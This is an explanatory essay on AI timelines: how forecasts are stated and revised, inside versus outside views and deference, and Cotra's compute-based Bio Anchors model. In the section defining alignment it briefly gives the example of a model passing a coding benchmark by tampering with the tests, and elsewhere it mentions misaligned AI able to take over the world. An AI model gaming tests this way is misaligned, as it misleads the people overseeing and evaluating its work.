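# AI Timelines: Deferring to Others, Forming an Inside View, and How Much Machine Learning to Learn First

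## What an AI timeline is and where estimates stand

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level, such as the ability to do most office work or to carry out AI research without human help. Timelines come from surveys of researchers, prediction websites, statistical models and the guesses of individuals who follow the field. They matter because people plan around them, though most of these people cannot check the dates they hear. A student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job needs some view of how much will have changed by the end of the degree, and so does a foundation deciding how fast to spend its money.

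*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the US policy research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts moved from mid-century toward the near term in about five years. Estimates published in 2026 still range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

### Some machine learning vocabulary

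Nearly every forecast concerns machine learning, in which developers fit a model to data instead of programming its behaviour by hand. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on some examples, measures how wrong the output was, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a huge number of times with new examples. For a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, most of the early training consists of predicting the next piece of a text, and later stages reward answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Developers don't specify in advance what abilities the model will have and must test it after training to find out, which is a large part of why forecasting is hard.

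Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each text fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People in the field also use "compute" loosely to mean chips and data centres.

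Scaling laws are empirical relationships between training compute and a model's error. In the simplest form, error = a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by another 11%. Sarma and colleagues count this relationship among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive signal. But the error is usually measured on predicting text, and no agreed formula converts it into, say, the ability to run a research project, so anyone who forecasts a date from compute has to supply their own conversion.

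Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they measure more directly what a model can do. The leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the maximum, and test questions leak into training data, as Sarma and colleagues point out. A rising score can therefore overstate progress, and a score that stays near the maximum gives almost no information.

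Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. It is separate from capability. For example, a model may be good enough at programming to pass every test in a benchmark, but do it by tampering with the tests. Much of the interest in timelines comes from people who worry that very capable systems will arrive before anyone knows how to align them.

### A date with a spread

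An AI timeline is best stated as a probability distribution rather than a single date. F(y) is the probability that the AI in question exists by the end of year y. The median, the number people usually quote, is the year in which F reaches 50%.

Scott Alexander is a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he estimated a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

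The 2034 median alone gives a poor picture of this distribution. Alexander put 25% on the eighteen months after he wrote, 25% on 2028 to 2034, and 25% on dates after 2045. The median also moves as time passes, even if he learns nothing else. If 2028 begins without AGI, the first 25% is ruled out. The chance of AGI by 2034 becomes (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or one in three, and the new median falls around 2039 or 2040 (interpolating in a straight line between his 2034 and 2045 figures). That five-year shift would follow from his original numbers, though a critic could call it a retreat from a failed forecast. In practice he would also have learned other things by then and might move his estimate either way.

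The mode is a different measure, the single most likely date. Alexander described his "modal scenario" as AGI in 2031, which doesn't fit well with his percentages. He gave 25% over eighteen months, or about 17 points a year, but an average of fewer than 4 points a year from 2028 to 2034. So 2031 is probably best read as the date in a representative story. People's stated probabilities are rough, and it is a mistake to read much into the exact year.

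Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on catastrophic risk, gave a clearer example of how a single number can mislead in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is known for very short timelines, had published a distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval (from the 10% point to the 90% point) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast a good deal earlier, but the example still holds.

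Alexander's estimates also assumed no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. In the same post, he gave about a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI passes the point where humans could no longer stop it. His overall expectation, pauses included, must therefore be later than the headline figures, but he did not state by how much.

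### What people are forecasting

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Writers set the threshold differently. Ord sets it at AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this kind of threshold because crossing it is likely to disrupt whatever comes later, so people would mostly want their plans to produce results before then.

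Definitions of AGI usually concern what a system can do rather than its effects. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Alexander's definition is easier to meet in one way, because it covers only knowledge work, which needs no robots, and harder in another, because its 90% threshold is much higher than "most".

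AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about full automation of labour, the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two would seem likely to arrive at nearly the same time. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as needing economic deployment as well as capability, which would account for some delay, but AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. Perhaps many respondents ignored the instruction, or perhaps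 "every task" and "every occupation" bring different pictures to mind. Either way, citing 2047 as what the experts think leaves out a very different answer from the same survey.

The gap persists in the newest round, which was answered in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its medians are 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey team suggests that definitions and wording play some part, but does not know why the difference is so large.

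Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development care most about milestones inside AI companies, and the AI Futures Project has defined several:

- An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This is the wording of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's August forecast.
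- A superhuman AI researcher is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made this the main target of their November forecast.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

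An automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one company while most other offices run much as before. Alexander estimated this lag separately, giving a 25% chance that AI does half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that it does so within ten. Someone wondering when their profession will change can therefore accept a very early capability date and still expect a decade of ordinary work, although Alexander thought superhuman AI would more likely than not arrive before this spread was complete.

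### Estimates as of late 2026

The biggest recent change came in November 2026, when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its central measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

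Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but not by as much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also thought much of the shift came from people catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months before.

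The table gives these forecasts beside the other main estimates, newest first.

| Forecaster and date | What arrives | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely at some point in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
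| Mowshowitz, November 2026 (thezvi) | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Later if companies or governments limit the pace |
| Alexander, June 2026 (Astral Codex Ten) | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | No catastrophe, no international pause |
| Ord, 2026 (Forethought) | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead | None stated |
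| Metaculus, a site that pools users' predictions, 2025 (Sarma and colleagues) | AGI by the site's own criteria, in a weaker and a stronger version | About five years ahead | None stated |
| AI Impacts survey, answers from December 2024 (Portfolio) | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2042 | Feasibility, not adoption |
| AI Impacts survey, answers from December 2024 (Portfolio) | Automation of all occupations | Median 2098 | Feasibility, not adoption |

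The estimates differ partly because some are older than others. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered nearly two years before the AI Futures Project's November update, and the HLMI median had already moved from about 2060 to 2042 over the two previous gaps between surveys. The estimates also use different definitions. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and machines that do every task in 2042 could both be right, but only if progress is fairly slow once AI has taken over AI research, and the AI Futures Project expects fast progress at that point. Some disagreement remains even after accounting for age and definitions. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

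The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both ways within a year, which is a reason to treat them with care. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August update's forecast was slightly earlier still. Then in November Eli Lifland, usually more cautious than Kokotajlo, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest jump followed METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as the group now infers from that report.

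Revising a forecast after a surprise that large is better than ignoring it, but frequent revisions make the numbers hard to compare over time, especially because the forecasts' assumptions changed too. In August, AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention. Some of its members had assumed that nothing would slow development, while the group's supplementary material implied an adjustment for slowdowns. Since then, its forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

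When forecasters revise their dates, the revisions also affect people who defer to them. Alexander wrote in June that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, and sided with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Lifland's dates are no longer late. Someone who adopted Alexander's 2034 in the summer was relying on Alexander, who was relying on Lifland, and it is unclear what date that person should accept after November.

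Checking the evidence directly is also difficult. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help competitors. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even an outsider with excellent technical knowledge would still have to take a good deal on trust.

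It is not safe to rely on the forecasters who sound most moderate, either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters, including himself, had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months. That finding is relevant to short-range predictions, but it does not settle whether 2027 or 2042 is the more accurate date for anything in the table.

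If people planning a career or a budget cannot tell which of these estimates is right, they could adopt the estimate of whoever seems most reliable, or study enough machine learning to judge the arguments directly.

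## What counts as an inside view

The term "inside view" has two meanings. In forecasting research, it is a prediction based on the details of the case at hand rather than on how often similar things happened before. In AI safety writing, it is a conclusion that a person reaches from their own model of how AI works rather than takes from somebody else. People who study machine learning to judge timelines for themselves usually mean the second. Psychologists have good evidence that people rely too heavily on inside views in the first sense. People sometimes cite this as a reason to defer to experts about AI, but that doesn't follow, because the evidence isn't about the second sense.

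### Case details and base rates

The forecasting meaning goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguished information about the particular case from information about how similar cases turned out. For a publisher predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are information about the case, and the usual sales of novels are the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on the details of the case even when these are scanty and unreliable, and give the base rate too little weight.

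One result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take despite plenty of experience with late ones. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, unusual weather and so on. Each problem is unlikely, but there are many. With 20 independent problems that each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People who plan from the details rarely do this calculation, and couldn't list every possible problem anyway. Asking how long such projects usually take avoids the need for a list, because past projects ran into these problems too.

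The best-known example is Kahneman's own story, told in *Beware the 'inside view'*, of leading a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel in the 1970s. He asked everyone to write down how long the remaining work would take, and they guessed between a year and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but still guessed about two years, like everyone else. The team finished eight years later. Kahneman thought it was a fluke that the base rate was so accurate in this instance, and that the general case for using base rates is that well-chosen past cases show roughly where the answer should lie.

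A forecaster can use both kinds of information. Kahneman and Tversky suggested moving an intuitive estimate toward the average for similar cases:

corrected estimate = average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − average)

Here ρ is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and the outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and the editor can pick the better seller from a pair 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky estimated ρ from that 80% as roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which gives a corrected forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor with no ability to predict sales would have a ρ of zero and should forecast the average.

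This is hard to apply to AI timelines. Nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of AGI, so ρ can't be estimated, and it is unclear which past events are similar enough to average. In the same report, Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, where the expert has to rely on the details alone. AGI looks at least as unusual. So most AI timelines probably rely heavily on an inside view in the forecasting sense, whatever their makers call them.

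### One's own model and deference

In AI safety, the contrast is between thinking for oneself and trusting others. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, caricatured the two extremes in slides titled *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*. At one extreme, a person has an argument from first principles for why AI safety matters and fully understands every step and all its implications. At the other, a person believes AI safety matters because Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, says so, and sees no need to know anything more. Nanda thinks both extremes are ridiculous.

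A base-rate forecast need not involve anyone else's opinion. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* describes a worker who can do 20% of a project per day and therefore expects to finish in five days. The same worker might remember finishing every previous project just before the deadline, and conclude that this one, due in 30 days, will take 30 days. The 30-day forecast is an outside view in the forecasting sense, even though the worker hasn't deferred to anyone.

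The two distinctions can combine in four ways:

| | Worked out personally | Taken from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| From the details of the case | Modelling how much compute AGI would need | Adopting the date of a forecaster who built such a model |
| From base rates | Counting how long past technologies took to arrive | Accepting a colleague's memory of how long similar projects took |

Kahneman's curriculum forecast belongs in the bottom right cell, because he took the base rate from the expert's memory. But if he had deferred to the group as a whole, expert included, he would have predicted about two years and been wrong by six. The planning fallacy is therefore a poor argument for deferring to a survey of AI researchers, though there may be good ones. The researchers may all have reasoned from the details of their own work, as the curriculum team did, in which case the median of their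 answers isn't a base rate.

### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

Kokotajlo, the *AI 2027* co-author, became so frustrated with this that he asked people to stop using the term "outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) opens with a claim about AGI takeoff, the period of rapid change that might follow the first AGI. Someone had said that since no one has ever seen a takeoff, any attempt to understand one must use outside view considerations. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because an outside view in the original sense needs past cases and would be much more useful if there had already been many takeoffs. The speaker presumably meant something else by the term, perhaps general caution or loose analogy, but this was hard to see because people used the same term for all of these.

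Kokotajlo then listed what he had heard people call an outside view, working from what he admitted was a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations. The list included:

- computing a probability from how often similar events had occurred
- extrapolating a trend
- averaging several methods
- deferring to a large group, such as the respondents to an expert survey
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
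- adjusting an estimate by feel to correct for a suspected bias

His list of things people called an inside view included having a detailed model, expertise in the subject, and deferring to a few trusted people. So people had used "outside view" for trusting many others and "inside view" for trusting a few. A well-known timelines model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra was on both lists.

For example, someone who says "on the outside view, AGI by 2030 is unlikely" might mean that few comparable technologies have arrived so quickly, that most surveyed researchers give a later date, or that the idea sounds far-fetched. A better set of historical cases would be a good reply to the first argument but irrelevant to the second. Kokotajlo mainly worried that the less rigorous methods get undeserved credit, because the research that made the outside view respectable was about base rates. He guessed that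 only about 20% of uses of the term still involved them. As far as he could tell, the term also meant base rates in *Superforecasting*, co-written by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments. He denied that Tetlock advised people to mix outside and inside views and weight them by intuition, though he admitted to having had that habit himself.

One reviewer, in a comment on the post, called the proposal too absolute, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" and nobody needs to give up those words. Another kept using both terms because they saw a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. That difference seems real and would explain much of what is on the two lists, but it doesn't explain why deferring to a few people should count as reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo conceded that it would be very sensible just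 to ask people what they mean, but he stood by the stronger version of the proposal. In a discussion of AI timelines, it is easy to say "base rate" or "deference" instead, and the listener then knows what kind of evidence would matter.

### Two honest medians from one person

A person's independent impression is what they would believe if they set aside what others believe, while their all-things-considered view gives weight to those beliefs too. The EA Forum wiki entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to blog discussions from before 2009 and notes that Gregory Lewis later came up with an equivalent pair of terms, "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

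Suppose a grant-maker builds her own model of AI progress and arrives at a median of 2045 for AGI. She also knows a forecaster whose median is 2030. She has read his arguments and isn't convinced, but he has thought about the question for much longer, so she gives his probabilities the same weight as her own. The figures below are invented.

| AGI by the end of | Her own model | The forecaster | Equal weight to each |
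|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 2035 | 30% | 75% | 52.5% |
| 2045 | 50% | 90% | 70% |

If the combined probability rises in a straight line between the dates shown, it passes 50% during 2035. So her all-things-considered view has a median of 2035, while her independent impression has a median of 2045. She could honestly give either as her timeline, as long as she explains which it is. The combined median isn't halfway between 2030 and 2045 because she averaged the probabilities, not the dates. It also depends a lot on how much she trusts him. If she gave her own model 80% of the weight, the combined median would be 2041.

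For her grants she would normally use the combined view, since it contains everything she knows, including that a well-informed person disagrees with her. In a discussion with other forecasters, her independent impression is often more useful. Suppose a colleague hears her say 2035, takes this for an independent opinion, and gives equal weight to her probabilities and the forecaster's. The colleague has given the forecaster 75% of the weight and her model only 25%, probably without realising it.

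Other people's arguments can change an independent impression, but the fact that they hold a view should not. If the forecaster sends her a new analysis of chip production and she finds it convincing, she should revise her own model. If she hears only that he has moved his median to 2028, her all-things-considered view should move, but her independent impression should stay at 2045. The two can be hard to keep separate, because after a few months she may not remember why she came to believe something.

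Published timelines often omit whether they are inside views or all-things-considered views. Alexander said he mostly deferred to others, so his 2034 date is an all-things-considered view, but readers still can't tell from it what he would have concluded on his own.

### A belief as a tree

In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed a strict rule, quoted on the EA Forum, that individual impressions should come only from evidence people have verified themselves. The economist Robin Hanson objected that evidence can be more or less indirect. One person recently looked something up in an encyclopedia, while another vaguely remembers doing so long ago, and it is unclear whether either has an impression or a belief taken from someone else. Under the strict rule, almost nobody has an independent impression of AI timelines, because almost nobody has personally checked the chip prices, test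 results and company accounts it would rely on.

Nanda (2022), in *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, treated the inside view as a matter of degree and described forming one as "zooming in". A person starts with a broad claim that they can't yet explain, which he calls a black box. They break it into smaller claims, then break those down in turn, forming a tree. Each breakdown is progress, even if it only produces several smaller black boxes. Wherever they stop, a black box remains, and for that part they are relying on someone else or on a hunch.

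In his slides, Nanda zoomed in on the claim that AGI is more likely than not within 50 years. He broke it into three parts:

- A good enough language model would be as intelligent as a human.
- Current methods will keep improving with more compute and data, as scaling laws suggest.
- There will be enough compute by 2070.

These claims are probabilistic, and a person should judge each one assuming the earlier ones are true. If each then has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 0.8³, or 51%, which barely supports the original claim. At 70% each, it is only 34%. Writing out the parts can therefore reveal overconfidence, but it can also make someone underconfident. AGI might arrive by some route other than language models, so the product is a lower limit on the chance of AGI. A person who keeps adding necessary steps and forgets the alternatives can make almost anything look improbable.

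The claim about compute could be broken down further into claims about the price of chips, the amount companies will spend and the supply of electricity. Forecasting the price of chips depends on how fast chips have improved in the past, and most people would stop there and use figures that somebody else collected. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave himself as an example in his comments on Nanda's post. He said he had an inside view on a method for predicting timelines from compute and comparisons with biology, but had never looked into the data behind Moore's law, the long-running trend of more transistors per chip, and deferred to others on that.

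Nanda thinks a complete inside view on timelines is impractical for anyone. It would take deep knowledge of economics, hardware, international relations, technology financing, deep learning and politics, and he guesses that no one is close to being an expert in all of them. So everyone defers to others on some claims, and it makes more sense to ask which claims a person has an inside view on than whether they have one.

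Shah agreed that the size of the tree a person can draw before having to defer is a good measure of how detailed their view is. He was less sure that drawing trees is a good way to build a view, because much of the difficulty is in choosing the right parts, and a beginner's first two levels will probably be bad. He added that he and another experienced researcher would differ in how they break down even the basic case for working on AI safety.

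A large tree can still be inaccurate, depending on which boxes remain closed. Someone might have opened 20 boxes that hardly affect the date, but not the one that mostly determines it.

### Understanding a view without being able to evaluate it

Nanda recommends understanding a view before evaluating whether it is true. By understanding, he means being able to explain how the view's parts fit together, well enough that the person who holds it would accept the explanation. He finds it very hard to understand and evaluate at once, because people accept an argument that sounds obvious or reject a strange one before they have understood it. He suggests writing down any doubtful step as an assumption, carrying on, and coming back to it later. He also thinks understanding other people's views is much more important than evaluating them.

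Shah doubted that understanding a view and being able to evaluate it can be so neatly separated. He asked Nanda to imagine Alice, who understands Bob's view well enough that she can make new predictions Bob would endorse and say how various kinds of evidence would change his mind. Shah had trouble picturing how Alice could do all that and still be unable to evaluate the view, and he asked for a concrete example.

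Nanda replied with the example of short timelines. He might study why people in the field expect them and see that it all follows if scaling laws continue to hold. He might still be confused about why people expect the laws to continue, while assuming that others know much more about it. He would then understand the view fairly well and might be comfortable deferring to it, but he couldn't really evaluate it. Shah answered that the part of the view Nanda can't evaluate in this case is exactly the part he doesn't understand. Shah thought the disagreement was mostly about words, and Nanda had already granted that it would be surprising to be literally unable to evaluate a view one understands.

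They seem to agree on the facts but differ over whether a person who hasn't opened the one closed box can claim to understand the view. Shah added that uncertainty about the closed box carries over into any decision that depends on it. Suppose someone in Nanda's position thinks AGI by 2035 has a 70% chance if scaling continues and a 10% chance if it does not. (These numbers are invented too.) If scaling has a 90% chance of continuing, the overall probability is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10%, or 64%. If it has a 50% chance, the overall probability is 40%. A person who can't choose between 90% and 50% has no firm probability of their own for AGI by 2035, however well they can explain the rest.

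They still know more than a person who only knows the forecaster's date. If scaling broke down next year, they would know to lower their estimate to about 10% without waiting to hear from the forecaster. They have an inside view on how the date depends on scaling, but defer on scaling itself.

### Hard cases

Suppose a student spends thirty minutes with a published spreadsheet that forecasts when AGI will arrive. The spreadsheet assumes that AGI needs 10³² FLOP of training compute, that the largest training run so far used 10²⁷, and that the largest run grows tenfold every two years. Under these assumptions, AGI is five tenfold increases, or ten years, away. The student thinks growth will be slower, enters two and a half years instead of two, and gets 12.5 years. The student has changed only one assumption, but the result may feel like their own timeline because nobody else has that exact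 date.

The student has moved the answer by two and a half years, but left alone the requirement of 10³² FLOP, which is much less certain. At 10³⁰ the answer would be 7.5 years, and at 10³⁶ it would be 22.5. So most of the forecast still comes from whoever built the spreadsheet, as does the assumption that compute determines the date. Even the number the student chose may not be very independent of the spreadsheet's default, because of what Kahneman and Tversky called anchoring, where people who adjust a starting value tend to stay too close to it.

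This is mostly deference, with an independent impression of one input. An accurate report would be "12.5 years, using this person's model with slower growth in compute". Similar dates from ten students who did the same exercise would be only weak evidence for those dates, because an error in the spreadsheet would affect all ten. To turn the exercise into an inside view, the student would need to be able to give reasons for the compute requirement, and to explain what the spreadsheet leaves out and roughly how much that could change the answer.

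**Technical reasons from a trusted person.** Someone hears from a respected researcher that AGI is five years away because AI systems can handle longer and longer tasks. They find the argument convincing and can repeat it accurately. Whether this is an inside view depends on what convinced them. If the same argument from a stranger would not have convinced them, they are probably deferring to the researcher, even though the technical reasons make it feel like an inside view.

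A listener can check whether they are deferring by imagining that the researcher drops the view tomorrow without explaining why. This should change the listener's all-things-considered view, because the researcher may have found a flaw the listener missed, but not their independent impression, because they have learned nothing new about AI. If they would have no opinion left, they were deferring.

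Even a listener who judges the argument carefully depends on the researcher's choice of which arguments to mention. The researcher may have left out the best counterarguments or never have heard them. Looking for counterarguments elsewhere would help. It's reasonable to use trust to choose which arguments to spend an afternoon on, and hearing reasons is still better than hearing only a date, because the listener can check the reasons later.

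An expert who draws their own conclusion from a colleague's measurement is not deferring in any sense that matters here, although Salamon and Rayhawk's rule would not count the result as an independent impression. Examples include an astronomer who uses another observatory's data and a machine learning researcher who uses someone else's test results. The expert should also be able to explain how the measurement could be wrong, and what they would conclude if the true figure were half as large. Shah's use of Moore's law data looks like another example.

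Reports often mix measurements with judgements. METR's figure of 1.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic is a measurement, but METR's conclusion that AI caused most of that speed-up is a judgement, which outsiders cannot fully check. An expert who enters 1.9 into their own model is relying on METR's measurement, but if they also assume that AI caused most of the speed-up, they are deferring to METR's judgement. That assumption may affect their forecast more than anything they worked out themselves.

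## Estimating timelines from computing power

Anyone who builds a timeline from other people's figures has to decide which figures to trust. The best-known timeline based on computing power comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. The report is known as Bio Anchors because Cotra used the human brain and its evolution to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Her median was about 2050, later than most forecasts discussed today, and critics have since identified fairly precisely which inputs made it so late.

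Cotra warned in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that she had mostly worked on the model's structure and that many of the numbers were still in flux.

She also narrowed the question from when transformative AI will arrive to when a project could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls her answer a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date. Training one giant model is a brute-force method, and someone might find a cheaper one first.

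### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra started with how much computation the brain does. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put it between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Scott Alexander explained the reasoning in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to perhaps one FLOP, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that AI would be somewhat less efficient than nature, so she multiplied by ten and estimated that a human-level model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run.

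Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra assumed that a model of this kind would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, against about 10¹¹ for GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. She used scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need, and from this estimated that training would take H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the "effective horizon length" in seconds.

The horizon, H, is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. For playing a slot machine it is about a second, and for starting a company it might be ten years. Even with H at one second, 10³⁰ FLOP is enough to run the model for 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years. Cotra had no good way of choosing H. She considered values from one second to 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years), split them into short, medium and long ranges, and named H as her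 largest source of uncertainty.

She also tried three other ways of getting a requirement:

- The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. This is only about three times what GPT-3 took, so Cotra adjusted it upward and gave it little weight.
- The evolution anchor counts what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Cotra treated the average animal as a nematode worm, and 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP per second comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.
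- The genome anchor is a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, trained with a long horizon.

| Anchor | FLOP in Alexander's account | Median FLOP in Epoch AI's account | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
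| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The two accounts differ on which of the short and long horizons got 15% and which got 20%. Most of the other differences arise because Alexander's neural network figures match the bottom of each horizon range while Epoch AI's are near the middle, and because Epoch AI's lifetime figure includes the upward adjustment. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

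### When someone could afford it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed three trends would make training affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varied with the anchor.

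Combining the anchors and trends, she estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of very early arrival, because unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and underestimated the chance of arrival by the later dates, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

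A simplified version of the calculation starts by assuming that training the model takes 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. By 2025 the price of computing has halved twice, so a developer with $1 billion can buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improve at the same rate, each FLOP accomplishes as much as four did in 2020, so the purchase is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is short of the requirement by a factor of about 625,000, or 19.25 doublings. Growth in spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, and cheaper computing and better algorithms add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3. The developer therefore needs 19.25 / 1.3, or about 15 more years, and can train the model in 2040.

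The next table changes one input at a time. It leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, but keeps her cap on spending.

| Change | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Price halves every 3.5 years instead of 2.5 | 2042 |
| Spending doubles every 3 years instead of 2 | 2042 |
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months instead of 30 | 2036 |
| Algorithmic efficiency triples every year | 2030 |
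| The requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP instead of 10³³ | 2050 |

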